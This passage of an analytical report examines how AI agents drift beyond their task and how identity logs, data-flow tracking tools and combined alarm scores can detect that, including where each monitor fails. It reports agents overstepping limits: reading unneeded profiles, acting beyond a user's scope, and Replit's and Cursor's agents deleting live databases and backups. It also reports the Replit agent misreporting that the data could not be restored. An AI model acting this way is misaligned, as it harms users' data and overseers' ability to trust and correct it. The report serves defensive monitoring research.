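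Most of this drift was avoidable. Models completed 86.18% of the 644 tasks in this part of the analysis without drift in at least one run. This is a lenient measure, because eight models each made up to four attempts at every task. About a third of the attempts were clean on the average task. Models completed 35 tasks only with drift, and no model completed the remaining 54.

These figures come from a stress test and don't show how common drift is in ordinary work. Two models each tried every draft task four times, and the task passed automatically only if at least two of the eight runs took a planted shortcut. Otherwise, another model rewrote the task, often to make the shortcut more tempting. About half the tasks still failed after three rounds and went to a person for review. One of the two trial models was the smaller Qwen model, which has the highest drift rate in the benchmark, at 61%.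 That rate is probably somewhat inflated, because the selection favoured tasks on which the model drifted.

The tasks vary in quality. One person audited 20 of them and found that the intended compliant path met the requirements in 14 (70%) and that the success criteria were valid in 14 (70%). Only 12 passed all five checks. With such a small sample, 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. A path also failed the audit if it contained an unnecessary step, so a faulty path doesn't mean that the task forces agents to drift. The clean runs are better evidence that agents could have stayed within bounds, though faulty success criteria may have affected some of those too.

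### Data shortcuts and data monitoring

Data drift is the most common kind in these results, which seems to favour monitoring data, but the benchmark's design could have produced this pattern. Of the planted shortcuts, 32.9% involve data, 26.9% involve scope, and the remaining 40% involve time or tools. An average task has about 2 data shortcuts and 1.6 scope shortcuts.

A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes each scope shortcut independently with probability $p$. Its 12.8% rate of scope drift then gives

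$$1-(1-p)^{1.6}=0.128\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.082$$

If it took data shortcuts just as readily, it would cross the data boundary in $1-(1-0.082)^2$, or about 16%, of runs. It actually crossed the boundary in 45% of runs, so the larger number of data shortcuts explains only a small part of the gap.

The strength of the temptation may explain more of it. Cao and colleagues used a model to rewrite tasks and told it to add a vague requirement, such as an appropriate tone, if the request gave agents no reason to look for more context. Their stated aim was to motivate data drift. The scheduling task contains such a requirement. The user, Priya, wants the follow-up to suit "the team's familiarity with each other", and a tool then mentions that the voters' profiles may help with this. Ten models ran this task 40 times in total, and 19 of the runs drifted. The agent opened the profiles in 16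 of those 19, while none of them scheduled the reminder that another tool suggested. A colleague who got the same request from Priya might have opened the profiles too.

The categories also overlap. In Priya's task, the benchmark classifies saving the poll's result and the voters' addresses to memory as scope drift, but this also fits its definition of time drift, which covers an agent that stores information after a one-off task. The share of each type depends partly on how such cases are classified.

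A data monitor might not detect data drift, even if such drift is as dominant as the results suggest, because the term "data drift" refers only to the boundary that the agent crossed. Opening a profile is a read, and rules about where data may go don't apply until the agent tries to send something. An ordinary access log that names the agent would show the same read. Cao and colleagues tested neither kind of monitor. Their own detector, a list of forbidden calls for each task, is closest to a written statement of purpose.

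A monitor that caught every data drift and nothing else would also miss many runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57.1% of runs and crossed the data boundary in 45.2%, so the share of its drifting runs with no data drift is

$$\frac{0.571-0.452}{0.571}\approx0.21$$

The same calculation for other models gives the last column below.

| Model | Runs that drifted | Runs with data drift | Drifting runs without data drift |
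|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 45% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61% | 45% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 6% | 64% |

Data drift usually occurs in the first half of a run, whereas the other three kinds occur later. An alarm triggered by an early read could therefore give an analyst time to step in. But it would be a poor warning of the other kinds, because data drift's correlation with each of them is only 0.11 to 0.15.

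### One action of each kind

The next table gives one example action for each boundary. Three are shortcuts planted in Priya's task, and the command-line example is invented. The identity record is assumed to include the delegation and a baseline, and the data record is assumed to include labels and permitted readers.

| Action | Identity record | Data record | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
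| Data: opens the voters' profiles | the agent read the profiles for Priya, perhaps for the first time | personal data reached the agent | whether the follow-up needed the profiles |
| Tools: counts the votes with a command-line tool | the agent used a tool that it rarely uses | the same votes and the same total | whether the company allows that tool for this job |
| Scope: sends calendar invitations to the voters | the agent sent four invitations for Priya | the meeting time went to people who may know it | whether Priya wanted to check them first |
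| Time: schedules a reminder for a later day | the agent called the scheduler for Priya | a stored message with the poll's link | whether the job included later reminders |

Identity monitoring has its clearest advantage when the agent uses the command-line tool. The agent reads votes it is allowed to read and reports the correct total, so the data looks normal. An identity baseline would flag the new tool, unless the agent shares an account with a programming agent that uses the command line all day.

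The invitations are harder to detect in either record. If the agent often sends invitations, these match its baseline, and every recipient may be allowed to know when the meeting is. The emailed report that contained plans from confidential board minutes would show clearly in the data record, provided the label on the minutes survives the rewriting, although the benchmark classes that email as scope drift too. So which record is more useful depends on both the type of boundary and whether the action sent protected data to somebody who isn't allowed to read it.

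The agent schedules the reminder during the task, but the scheduler sends it days later, possibly under its own account and after Priya's delegation has expired. An identity monitor can attribute the message to the agent only if the message keeps a reference to the original delegation.

The entries in the last column mostly concern purpose, and a check against Priya's request would not reliably supply them. Cao and colleagues had three language models judge the first violation in each of 600 drifting runs. By majority vote, the judges found that about 97% of these violations served the task. This estimate is rough because the judges agreed little more often than chance would predict, given how rarely they chose any other answer. Still, a monitor such as Task Shield, which checks whether a call contributes to the user's goal, would probably allow many of these violations.

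### Linking actions to a delegation

Even the identity column requires more information than most logs contain, because they often lack anything like the hospital's case number. If Priya also asks the agent to write to each team member about their working hours, it may well need to read the profiles for that second job, and the log won't show which job each read was for.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that this problem has no general solution after the fact. Ordinary logs record who did what, and traces record which call led to which, but neither necessarily records which delegation a call was made under. One delegation can also start several unconnected chains of calls. They prove that different assignments of actions to delegations can produce identical logs.

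The proof is simple because it assumes that the log contains no information about delegations. The illustration is meant to show two different ways to divide six actions between two delegations, one by trace and one by tool, but both put the same three actions under the first delegation. The general point still holds, as Priya's two jobs show.

Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, propose a gateway that attaches a delegation number to each tool call as it happens. An analyst could then retrieve everything the agent and its sub-agents did for the poll. They state that this establishes attribution but not intent, since an action caused by an injected command gets the same delegation number as any other. Their format also has optional fields for data sensitivity and for whether an action stayed inside the company, so an identity record with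 those fields filled in would also contain part of the data record.

A delegation number doesn't show whether the agents passed on the user's limits correctly. *MasDrift* (2026) studies this problem in groups of agents with no attacker, a case that Cao and colleagues leave out of their benchmark. Under the paper's rule, agents may neither widen the authority they received nor use it too early. Suppose Priya asks for draft invitations that she can check, and the first agent tells a second to send the invitations. Both agents may have permission to send, so the scopes in the chain look correct and the record leads back to Priya, even though the first agent's instruction left out her limit. The data record doesn't show the problem either, because the recipients are allowed to know the meeting time. A monitor would have to compare the first agent's instruction with what Priya asked for.

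### The Replit deletion

An agent can also do serious damage without sending data anywhere. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the working system (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

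According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live data because the app used one database for both development and real work, which SaaStr hadn't realised. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after some queries came back empty, and that it also kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr was an unhappy customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

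The agent's explanations are much weaker evidence. It claimed to have panicked, but a language model produced that text in answer to a question, and it is not a record of what caused the commands. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and the rollback worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces a report by The Register. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as covered by a rollback. A monitor that relied on the agent's report would have recorded a permanent loss that had not happened.

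An identity record would have shown that Replit's agent, working for Lemkin, ran the commands with valid access. This would have helped establish responsibility but might not have raised an alarm. Coding agents often delete and rebuild test tables, and here the test and live data were in the same database, so the agent's baseline could have included many harmless deletions that looked much like the harmful one. The format Mishra and Sharad propose might not distinguish the harmful deletion from the others either. It requires only four kinds of action (read, write, share and invoke) and leaves "delete" optional, so a minimal log might record the deletion of a database as a write.

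Okta, which sells identity software, presents the deletion as proof that every security problem with agents is one of identity and authorization. It attributes the deletion to consent fatigue from too many approval requests, but in SaaStr's account the agent acted without asking. Short-lived credentials, one of Okta's remedies, would have done little because the agent was in an active session. Okta's case is stronger on prevention, since requiring human approval before destructive commands or narrowing the agent's access could have stopped the deletion. Replit's main remedy was to narrow access. It separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to development databases by default. But this restriction doesn't detect misuse by an agent that has legitimate access to live data.

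### Flow rules and deletions

A rule about where data may go has nothing to check when an agent deletes a database. In the version with reader lists, the set of recipients $R$ must lie within the set of people who may read all the sources. A deletion has no recipients, so the condition becomes

$$\varnothing\subseteq S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_n$$

This is always true, however sensitive the records are. The rule protects confidentiality, and the agent revealed nothing.

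FIDES's rule about trusted data could stop a deletion caused by a hidden command in an email. But SaaStr's agent was apparently reacting to an empty result from SaaStr's own database, which a company would normally label as trusted, so the rule would let the agent continue.

The data-based view can still cover deletions if the monitor also follows changes to data. Let $I_0$ be the set of record numbers before the agent starts and $I_1$ the set afterwards. The share of the original records that the agent removed is

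$$L=\frac{|I_0\setminus I_1|}{|I_0|}$$

If all 1,206 executive records disappear, $L$ is 1, whoever issued the command and whether or not anything left the company. The Register reported that the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Comparing the records' ID numbers is therefore safer than counting rows. If an agent deleted 1,206 real records and inserted 1,206 invented ones under new ID numbers, the row count would not change, but $L$ would still be 1. If the agent kept the old ID numbers and overwrote the names, the monitor would have to compare the contents too.

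Replit already had the material for such a comparison. Its *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes saved states that include the database's data and structure. These are meant for recovery, but a program could also compare each new checkpoint with the one before. However, it would detect a deletion only at the next checkpoint. The database could intervene sooner by counting the records a command would delete and holding any command above a limit, such as 1% of a table, until a person approved it.

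Such a limit would also stop legitimate work. Companies delete old records in bulk and developers clear out test data, so size alone doesn't distinguish a routine clean-up from a disaster. Deletions during the freeze would have been easy to judge, because any change to the live system was then outside the agent's purpose. Ordinary code could enforce that rule by refusing all writes until Lemkin lifted the freeze. SaaStr says that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, and that the planning-only mode Replit introduced afterwards didn't seem to enforce one either.

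The monitor has to keep its earlier copy of the data somewhere the agent's credentials don't reach. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one call also deleted the backups at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and caused a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the agent's access token had broad permissions. A monitor that compared the database with those backups would have lost its reference copy along with the data. Even with a safe copy, an alarm after the call could only have started the recovery sooner,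 so the check on bulk deletions has to run before the command takes effect.

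## Whether data can be followed after a language model rewrites it

A database record keeps its ID number until somebody deletes or overwrites that number, so a program can check whether the number is still there. A sentence in the manager's mailbox has no ID number. If the email agent reads the sentence and a language model rewords it for a customer, the draft may contain the same information without sharing a phrase with the original sentence.

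### Where ordinary tracking stops

Engineers have long used taint tracking to follow data through ordinary programs. A tracker marks each value from an untrusted or secret source, then every value the program computes from it. It uses each function's code to determine which inputs affect the result, but it can't do this for a language model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind Sightline, reports that established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's answer as a source, so they lose track of any data that passes through a model.

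The paper sorts 8,119 input-output pairs from open-source programs by how much of the input survives in the output. The examples below are from its scale.

| What survives | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| exact words | "GDP of France" | a sentence containing that phrase |
| meaning | "fix the login bug" | "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| main points | a 500-word document | a two-sentence summary |
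| one signal | a product review | the score 4 |
| nothing visible | a general instruction to be helpful | an answer with no trace of it |

A search for exact text works only for the first row, but that row includes some of the most damaging leaks, because a password or access key must be copied exactly to be useful. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) planted recognisable fake keys in files and databases, gave agents ordinary work with no attacker involved, and searched their later tool calls for the same strings. On tasks the agent could have completed without the keys, such as writing a summary or a script, the benchmark counted a violation in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. Simple matching can therefore find a real problem, but it would miss the manager's reworded sentence.

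### Three kinds of flow

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, divide the flows from a source to a sink into three kinds:

- **Content that survives rewording.** The agent summarises or translates a document, and its information appears in an email or report.
- **Influence on a decision.** An agent reads that a supplier has closed and orders from another one. The order doesn't mention the closure, but the agent would not have placed it without the notice.
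- **Reuse from memory.** The agent saves something in one session and uses it in a later one.

Their example of the third kind is a financial forecast. On day 1, an agent saves a confidential note that a project called Atlas should bring in $84.6 million. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the figure in the report. Each session looks ordinary by itself, because the first ends with a saved note and the second begins with a normal search of the agent's memory.

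The third kind overlaps with the other two, because a saved note must still either supply content or influence a decision. In the forecast example, the figure stays the same, so a text search would find it if the monitor still had the day 1 document. But a monitor may discard its labels when a session ends. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent saves a condensed note instead of the original. The note can keep what matters for a later action but lose any mention of the outside source.

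### How NeuroTaint works

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find all three kinds of flow in the log of a finished run. The log includes the agent's tool calls and the model's intermediate reasoning. A policy file lists which tools are sources and which are sinks.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph in which each tool call is a node and the links carry a label that identifies the original source. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves the text. In the forecast example, this connects the day 1 note to the day 4 report. NeuroTaint doesn't raise an alarm based on this connection alone, because the agent could retrieve the forecast without using it.

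When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares the input to that sink with every source that the graph connects to it. It tries four comparisons, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to the source text when the agent receives it, and looks for the code in the sink.
2. **Shared wording.** It measures how much of the shorter text also appears in the other.
3. **Meaning.** A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
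4. **Parts of the source.** It compares sections of a long document separately, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole web page.

For source text $x$ and sink text $y$, with embeddings $e(x)$ and $e(y)$, the scores for wording and meaning are

$$s_{\text{wording}}=\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(x,y)|}{\min(|x|,|y|)},\qquad s_{\text{meaning}}=\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(y)\rVert}$$

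The usual thresholds are 0.15 for wording and 0.60 for meaning, or 0.85 for the meaning of text retrieved from memory. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of items that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the forecast example, eight of the source sentence's 16 words reappear in order in the report, which gives a wording score of 0.5.

The program may not use this formula exactly. If it allows gaps, common words such as "the" and "to" could push many unrelated texts above 0.15. Elsewhere, the paper refers to contiguous overlap. The longest unbroken run of shared words in the paper's own forecast example is two words, which gives 0.125 and no match, whereas allowing gaps gives a match. The comparison of meaning might still find the example if gaps are not allowed.

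If none of the four comparisons finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's call. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. In the supplier example, the model would see the same history without the closure notice. If the answer is that the agent would not have placed the order, NeuroTaint reports that the notice influenced the decision. When there are several possible sources, it replaces them one at a time.

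### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues also built the main test, TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Half the scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. The agents ran each scenario five times on GPT-4.1-mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if the monitor flagged at least three of the runs. They compared the monitor with FIDES, which blocks actions according to data labels.

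| Monitor | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint found more flows of every broad kind:

| Kind of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Reworded or scattered text | 60 | 52 | 40 |
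| Text from a trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |

NeuroTaint found 35 of the 42 flows in which the agent had reworded the text several times, and the 7 it missed were more than half of all its misses. Its false alarms are more worrying. In 14 scenarios, the output covered the same subject as the source but did not come from it, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. If user A writes to a customer about a late delivery that the manager also mentions in her mailbox, NeuroTaint might well report a leak even though the draft came only from the contact record.

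TaintBench has few such cases. NeuroTaint flagged 15 of the 20 scenarios in which the output shared the source's subject or could have come from the model's general knowledge, but only 1 of the other 180 scenarios without a flow. If the harmless scenarios were split evenly between these two groups, NeuroTaint would raise about 76 false alarms at the same rates, and its precision would fall to

$$\frac{187}{187+76}\approx0.71$$

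A company whose agents work on closely related documents all day should therefore expect a lower precision than 0.921.

A second model can remove some of the false alarms. Cai and colleagues gave all 203 flagged scenarios to Claude Opus 4.6, which dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the real flows. However, it was instructed to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive, and real documents contain no such markers.

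On two outside benchmarks, NeuroTaint had almost no advantage. InjecAgent tests agents against injected commands, and ToolEmu simulates risky uses of tools.

| Benchmark | F1 of NeuroTaint | F1 of FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, base version | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced version | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| ToolEmu, 79 cases with injection-like risks | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Cai and colleagues point out that these benchmarks label unsafe actions instead of flows. This is a fair explanation, but it means the evidence for NeuroTaint's advantage comes entirely from TaintBench.

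The audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per execution, and each question to the judge uses about 457 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. This overhead is small enough for routine use. However, the audit happens after the run, so an analyst can use NeuroTaint to find out that the manager's words reached a customer but not to stop the email.

### A benchmark close to the tool

TaintBench's categories closely match NeuroTaint's stages. Fifteen scenarios depend on an exact marker, 45 on shared wording, 15 on separate parts of a source and 40 on influence. Such a benchmark can show whether each stage works, but is less likely to reveal a kind of flow that the tool's designers didn't think of. The 400 scenarios also come from shared templates adapted to each framework, so they provide less evidence than 400 unrelated cases would.

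One threshold may also have favoured the tool. NeuroTaint required a meaning score of 0.95 instead of 0.60 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". The paper doesn't define these policies, but if they applied to scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in those scenarios. A company couldn't copy that setting, because it wouldn't know in advance which cases had no flow.

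The results also depend heavily on the agent's model. Recall fell from 0.935 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger models often refused before they reached a sink. Such runs contain no flow to detect, but they still count as misses because the benchmark's labels describe what each scenario was meant to produce. These recall figures therefore combine the agent's refusals with the monitor's failures, and separating the two requires checking what happened in each run.

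### Was the comparison with FIDES fair?

A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. FIDES had an F1 of only 0.522, which is strange because a system built on cautious labels should raise too many alarms but miss little.

The test setup may partly explain FIDES's low score. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The paper doesn't explain why, but the monitor may not have been receiving usable labels there. Without those four frameworks, its F1 rises to 0.58, still below the score for flagging everything.

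The results on influence are also hard to reconcile with the design of FIDES. If the supplier's closure notice came from an untrusted website and the planner read it, the rule about trusted data should stop the order, even though the order contains none of the notice's words. Yet the version in the test detected only 17 of the 40 influence flows. Cai and colleagues say their baseline treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow, which is simpler than labelling everything the planner has read.

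Their criticism is stronger for secrets, because FIDES deliberately does not track how a secret affects a decision, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also notes.

Of FIDES's 106 false alarms, 94 came from scenarios in which the agent used both a source and a sink but no data passed between them. These are errors in a test of provenance. But FIDES was designed to block actions that might be unsafe, and it has to decide before an email is sent, without knowing whether it contains anything from an untrusted page. Its verdict can therefore be reasonable even if the same verdict could be wrong from a system that examines the email afterwards.

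Cautious labels can also survive between sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the saved memory and suggests running FIDES on top. It also identifies a weakness in NeuroTaint, which stores labels without cryptographic protection. Somebody who can write to the agent's memory could change the label on the forecast, and the day 4 audit would then start from a false record.

### Predicting a re-run or carrying it out

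NeuroTaint tests for influence by having the judge read a changed history and predict what the agent would have done, without running the agent again. The confidence score is also the judge's own estimate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs better evidence. They say an investigator should restore the agent to a saved point, change only the part of its history in question and let it continue. They would also accept a predictor validated against such re-runs. Cai and colleagues instead validated their predictor against labels that describe how each scenario was supposed to work.

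A re-run can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so nothing else should have varied. Runs restored from identical snapshots differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once they included it, all 24 runs matched. A company that re-ran the supplier order would therefore first need to restore the agent with its history unchanged and check that it behaved as before.

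Replacing sources one at a time can also fail when two sources contain the same information. Suppose the agent reads two documents that both contain the forecast. If the monitor removes either one, the other still supplies the figure, so each test suggests that the removed document made no difference. Xu and colleagues tested this in the Sightline paper, using methods that remove an input and measure how the probability of the model's output changes. When they added two extra copies of the input, the AUROC of a simple removal test fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. NeuroTaint's judge might detect the second copy, but TaintBench has no separate category for this case.

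The opposite error occurs when an action needs two causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) simulates a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Testing each step alone gives too much credit to both, while evaluating them together gives them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. NeuroTaint reports both sources in such cases, which is sensible for an analyst deciding where to look.

*AgentSentry* (2026) also uses controlled re-runs, but before any damage is done, when a tool has returned new content and the agent has not yet committed to its next action. This adds work to the live run, but it could stop the order instead of explaining it later.

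### The closest independent evidence

No independent test of NeuroTaint appears to have been published, and Wang and colleagues list it as work that had not passed peer review. They also found that no benchmark in their catalogue covers the whole chain of provenance, from the first source to the final action.

The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared Sightline with seven other ways of inferring which inputs reached a model's output. They didn't run NeuroTaint, and they have an interest in Sightline's success, but they tested several of the same ideas on inputs from real programs. Three strong language models supplied the reference answers. The table shows the macro-F1 of some of the methods on outputs from the small model Qwen3-8B.

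| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Label every input | about 47% |
| Ask Qwen3-8B whether the output used the input | 50% |
| Remove the input and measure the change | 78% |
| Replace the input and measure the change | 80% |
| Sightline | 86% |

Qwen3-8B answered yes for about 99% of inputs, so a small model can be bad at judging where text came from. Changing the input and checking the model's response worked much better, but one replacement was not always enough. Xu and colleagues found 84 true flows in which one replacement left the output unchanged but another altered it. NeuroTaint's verdict may therefore depend on which neutral text it uses.

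Sightline also has a clearer way to control misses. Suppose a company has examples of true flows from 1,000 families of programs. It draws one flow from each family, scores them all and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next program resembles the others, the chance that Sightline misses a true flow drawn from it is at most

$$\frac{10}{1000+1}\approx1\%$$

At this setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best other method for each model removed 22% to 38%.

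A 1% miss rate applies to one model call, while an agent may rewrite the same information many times. If each rewrite independently had a 1% chance of losing the label, the chance of losing it somewhere in ten rewrites would be

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx9.6\%$$

Real errors are probably not independent, but NeuroTaint's misses on repeatedly reworded text suggest that long chains are a real difficulty.

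Sightline normally needs access to the model's internals. For a model that a company rents, it can instead run the recorded prompt and answer through an open model. Across twelve pairings of models, this changed macro-F1 by between −4.2 and +3.2 points. All the models in this test were small and open, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

### Cautious labels or inferred provenance

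Cautious labeling can block harmless text, but inferring provenance risks releasing confidential text. After one mailbox search, a cautious monitor labels the email agent's next thirty drafts confidential and blocks them all, even though only one rewords the manager's message. A monitor that infers provenance might release the 29 harmless drafts, but it might also release the reworded message.

An attacker also has more influence over inference than over cautious labels, which rewording can't remove. A comparison of meanings has a threshold, and an attacker who knows roughly where it lies can try to stay below it.

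Cautious labels are therefore the safer basis for blocking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or emails outside the company. Inferred provenance is more useful for investigation. An analyst who knows that a confidential forecast has leaked can use it to find the forecast's likely path through several sessions, then check the documents by hand.

The methods also work together. In FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, cautious labels determine which protected records a language model compares with a message, and the comparison covers paraphrases and coded references. This is a much narrower task than deciding whether the message contains anything confidential. But if a company lets the model's result override the label, every flow the model misses is a possible leak. The company could accept that risk for drafts to colleagues and still require a person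 to approve drafts to customers.

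## How many false alarms each record produces, and what joining them adds

An analyst can read only so many alarms in a day, so it matters how much each record reveals within that limit. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares eleven families of detector in a simulated company by the share of attacks each one finds with at most ten false alarms a day.

### The simulated company

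Canale modelled the company on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 people with 343 devices, and 23 services, such as mail and search, that run on 166 machines. Together they write about 415,000 entries a day to 35 logs. Some logs cover identity, such as sign-ins, credentials and approvals, and others cover data, such as database reads, file operations and transfers between sites. No label passes from a piece of data to anything derived from it, so the data record here shows only access and volume, which is less than FIDES or NeuroTaint would use.

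The study adds 26 types of attack. In one, an account signs in from Zurich and 40 minutes later from São Paulo. In another, an engineer uses an emergency privilege when there is no emergency, and in a third, a service reads whole tables of user data. The simulation also contains harmless work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to a real incident. Each run lasts 36 hours. The detectors learn during the first 12, and Canale scores them on the rest. Ten runs contain 359 scored attacks.

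None of the simulated workers is an agent built on a language model. The closest equivalent is a service, which has its own credentials and acts without a person present. In a log, a service that starts reading data it never needed before looks much like a drifting agent. Unlike a service, which repeats the same few operations, an agent chooses its own steps, so its baseline would probably be noisier and its false alarms more frequent.

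### Single signals against a budget of ten

| Detector | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, applied to single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Signals combined per identity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Signals combined per identity, with tuned rules | 63% | 11 | 63% |
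| The same, with risk passed between linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Canale fills the last column by sorting each detector's alarms by score and counting the attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day. The last detector finds 71% of attacks at both 10 and 19 false alarms a day because its lowest-scoring alarms reveal no further attacks.

The baselines flag new or excessive activity, much like those for agents. Some of them flag a dataset that has a new reader, so they are not purely an identity record. They find more than half of the attacks, but an analyst with time for ten false alarms would see only 7%.

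Tuned rules, which are ordinary rules with exceptions for identities that trigger them through harmless work, do far better. Security teams usually maintain their rules this way. Combining signals gains 11 percentage points over tuned rules, and passing risk between identities gains another 8. The advantage is real but much smaller than the comparison with baselines suggests.

The data-based monitors would also have trouble with such a budget. At NeuroTaint's false alarm rate of 8%, 10,000 harmless runs a day would produce about 800 false alarms. Ordinary runs may be easier to judge than test scenarios, but the rate would have to be 80 times lower to produce only ten false alarms a day.

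Canale's ten-alarm figures depend on having the correct labels, because the threshold comes from the same data as the score. Canale therefore also fixed thresholds on three simulated worlds and applied them to seven others. The tuned combinations found almost the same share of attacks, but exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven worlds. The simulation has about 35 attacks a day. At the more realistic rate of one a week, the best detector could raise 100 false alarms for every attack it found.

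### Combining signals

The detectors in the last three rows of the table keep a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1 for each identity, which may be a person, a device, a service or a job. Each new signal raises it according to

$$r_{\text{new}}=1-(1-r)(1-w),\qquad w=\frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

Here $s$ is the signal's own score and $f$ is how many times a day the rule behind it fires. The formula for $w$ gives common signals less weight. An alarm requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5.

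Suppose the email agent searches a manager's mailbox for the first time and then reads far more customer history than usual. Each signal has a score of 0.9. If each rule fires 9 times a day, both signals have a weight of $0.9/1.9\approx0.47$, and the risk is

$$1-(1-0.47)^2\approx0.72$$

This is just enough for an alarm. If each rule fires 90 times a day, the weights fall to 0.09 and the risk is 0.17. Reaching 0.7 would then take 13 such signals in quick succession. A signal with the same score from a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82 and would trigger an alarm by itself.

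With the discount, the formula finds 49% of attacks within the budget, compared with 10% without it and 2% when the scores are simply added. Combining signals also helps detect drift that consists of several minor oversteps. When Canale spread three faint anomalies over a few hours on one identity, fixed patterns detected 25% of these groups and the combined score detected 70%.

However, the discount can hide attacks when harmless new activity is common. In another experiment, attackers ran malicious programs that the company had never seen before. With no other new software, the combined score detected 70% of them. When staff also installed 300 harmless new programs a day, "first seen" became a common signal and the share fell to 5%. A company that introduces new agents every week could have the same problem with first mailbox searches.

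Risk also halves every six hours, so the two signals in the example must arrive within about 50 minutes of each other. After that, the first contributes less than the required 0.43. A longer half-life is not a good solution. When Canale raised it from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120, and the share of attacks found within the budget fell from 56% to 33%. An agent that drifts over weeks needs a separate monitor, such as one with a fixed baseline.

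### Passing risk between linked identities

An attack may leave one weak trace on a person, another on a session and a third on a database, none of which is enough on its own to raise an alarm. Canale's best detector links things whose identifiers appear in the same log entry, such as a person and their device, a service and the data it reads, or a job and the outside address it contacts. A signal on one thing also adds 40% of its weight to each thing directly linked to it.

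Suppose the email agent triggers one signal with a weight of 0.47, and so do the session it runs in, the mailbox it opens and the outside address it writes to. Without links, the agent's risk is 0.47. With links, it is

$$1-(1-0.47)(1-0.4\times0.47)^3\approx0.72$$

A shared mail server could spread suspicion across the whole company this way, so anything with more than 150 neighbours passes nothing on.

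Canale measured the effect of the links by removing only the passing of risk and keeping the same attacks and signals. The company's 35 logs fall into five layers, including administration and data storage. All figures are within the budget of ten false alarms a day.

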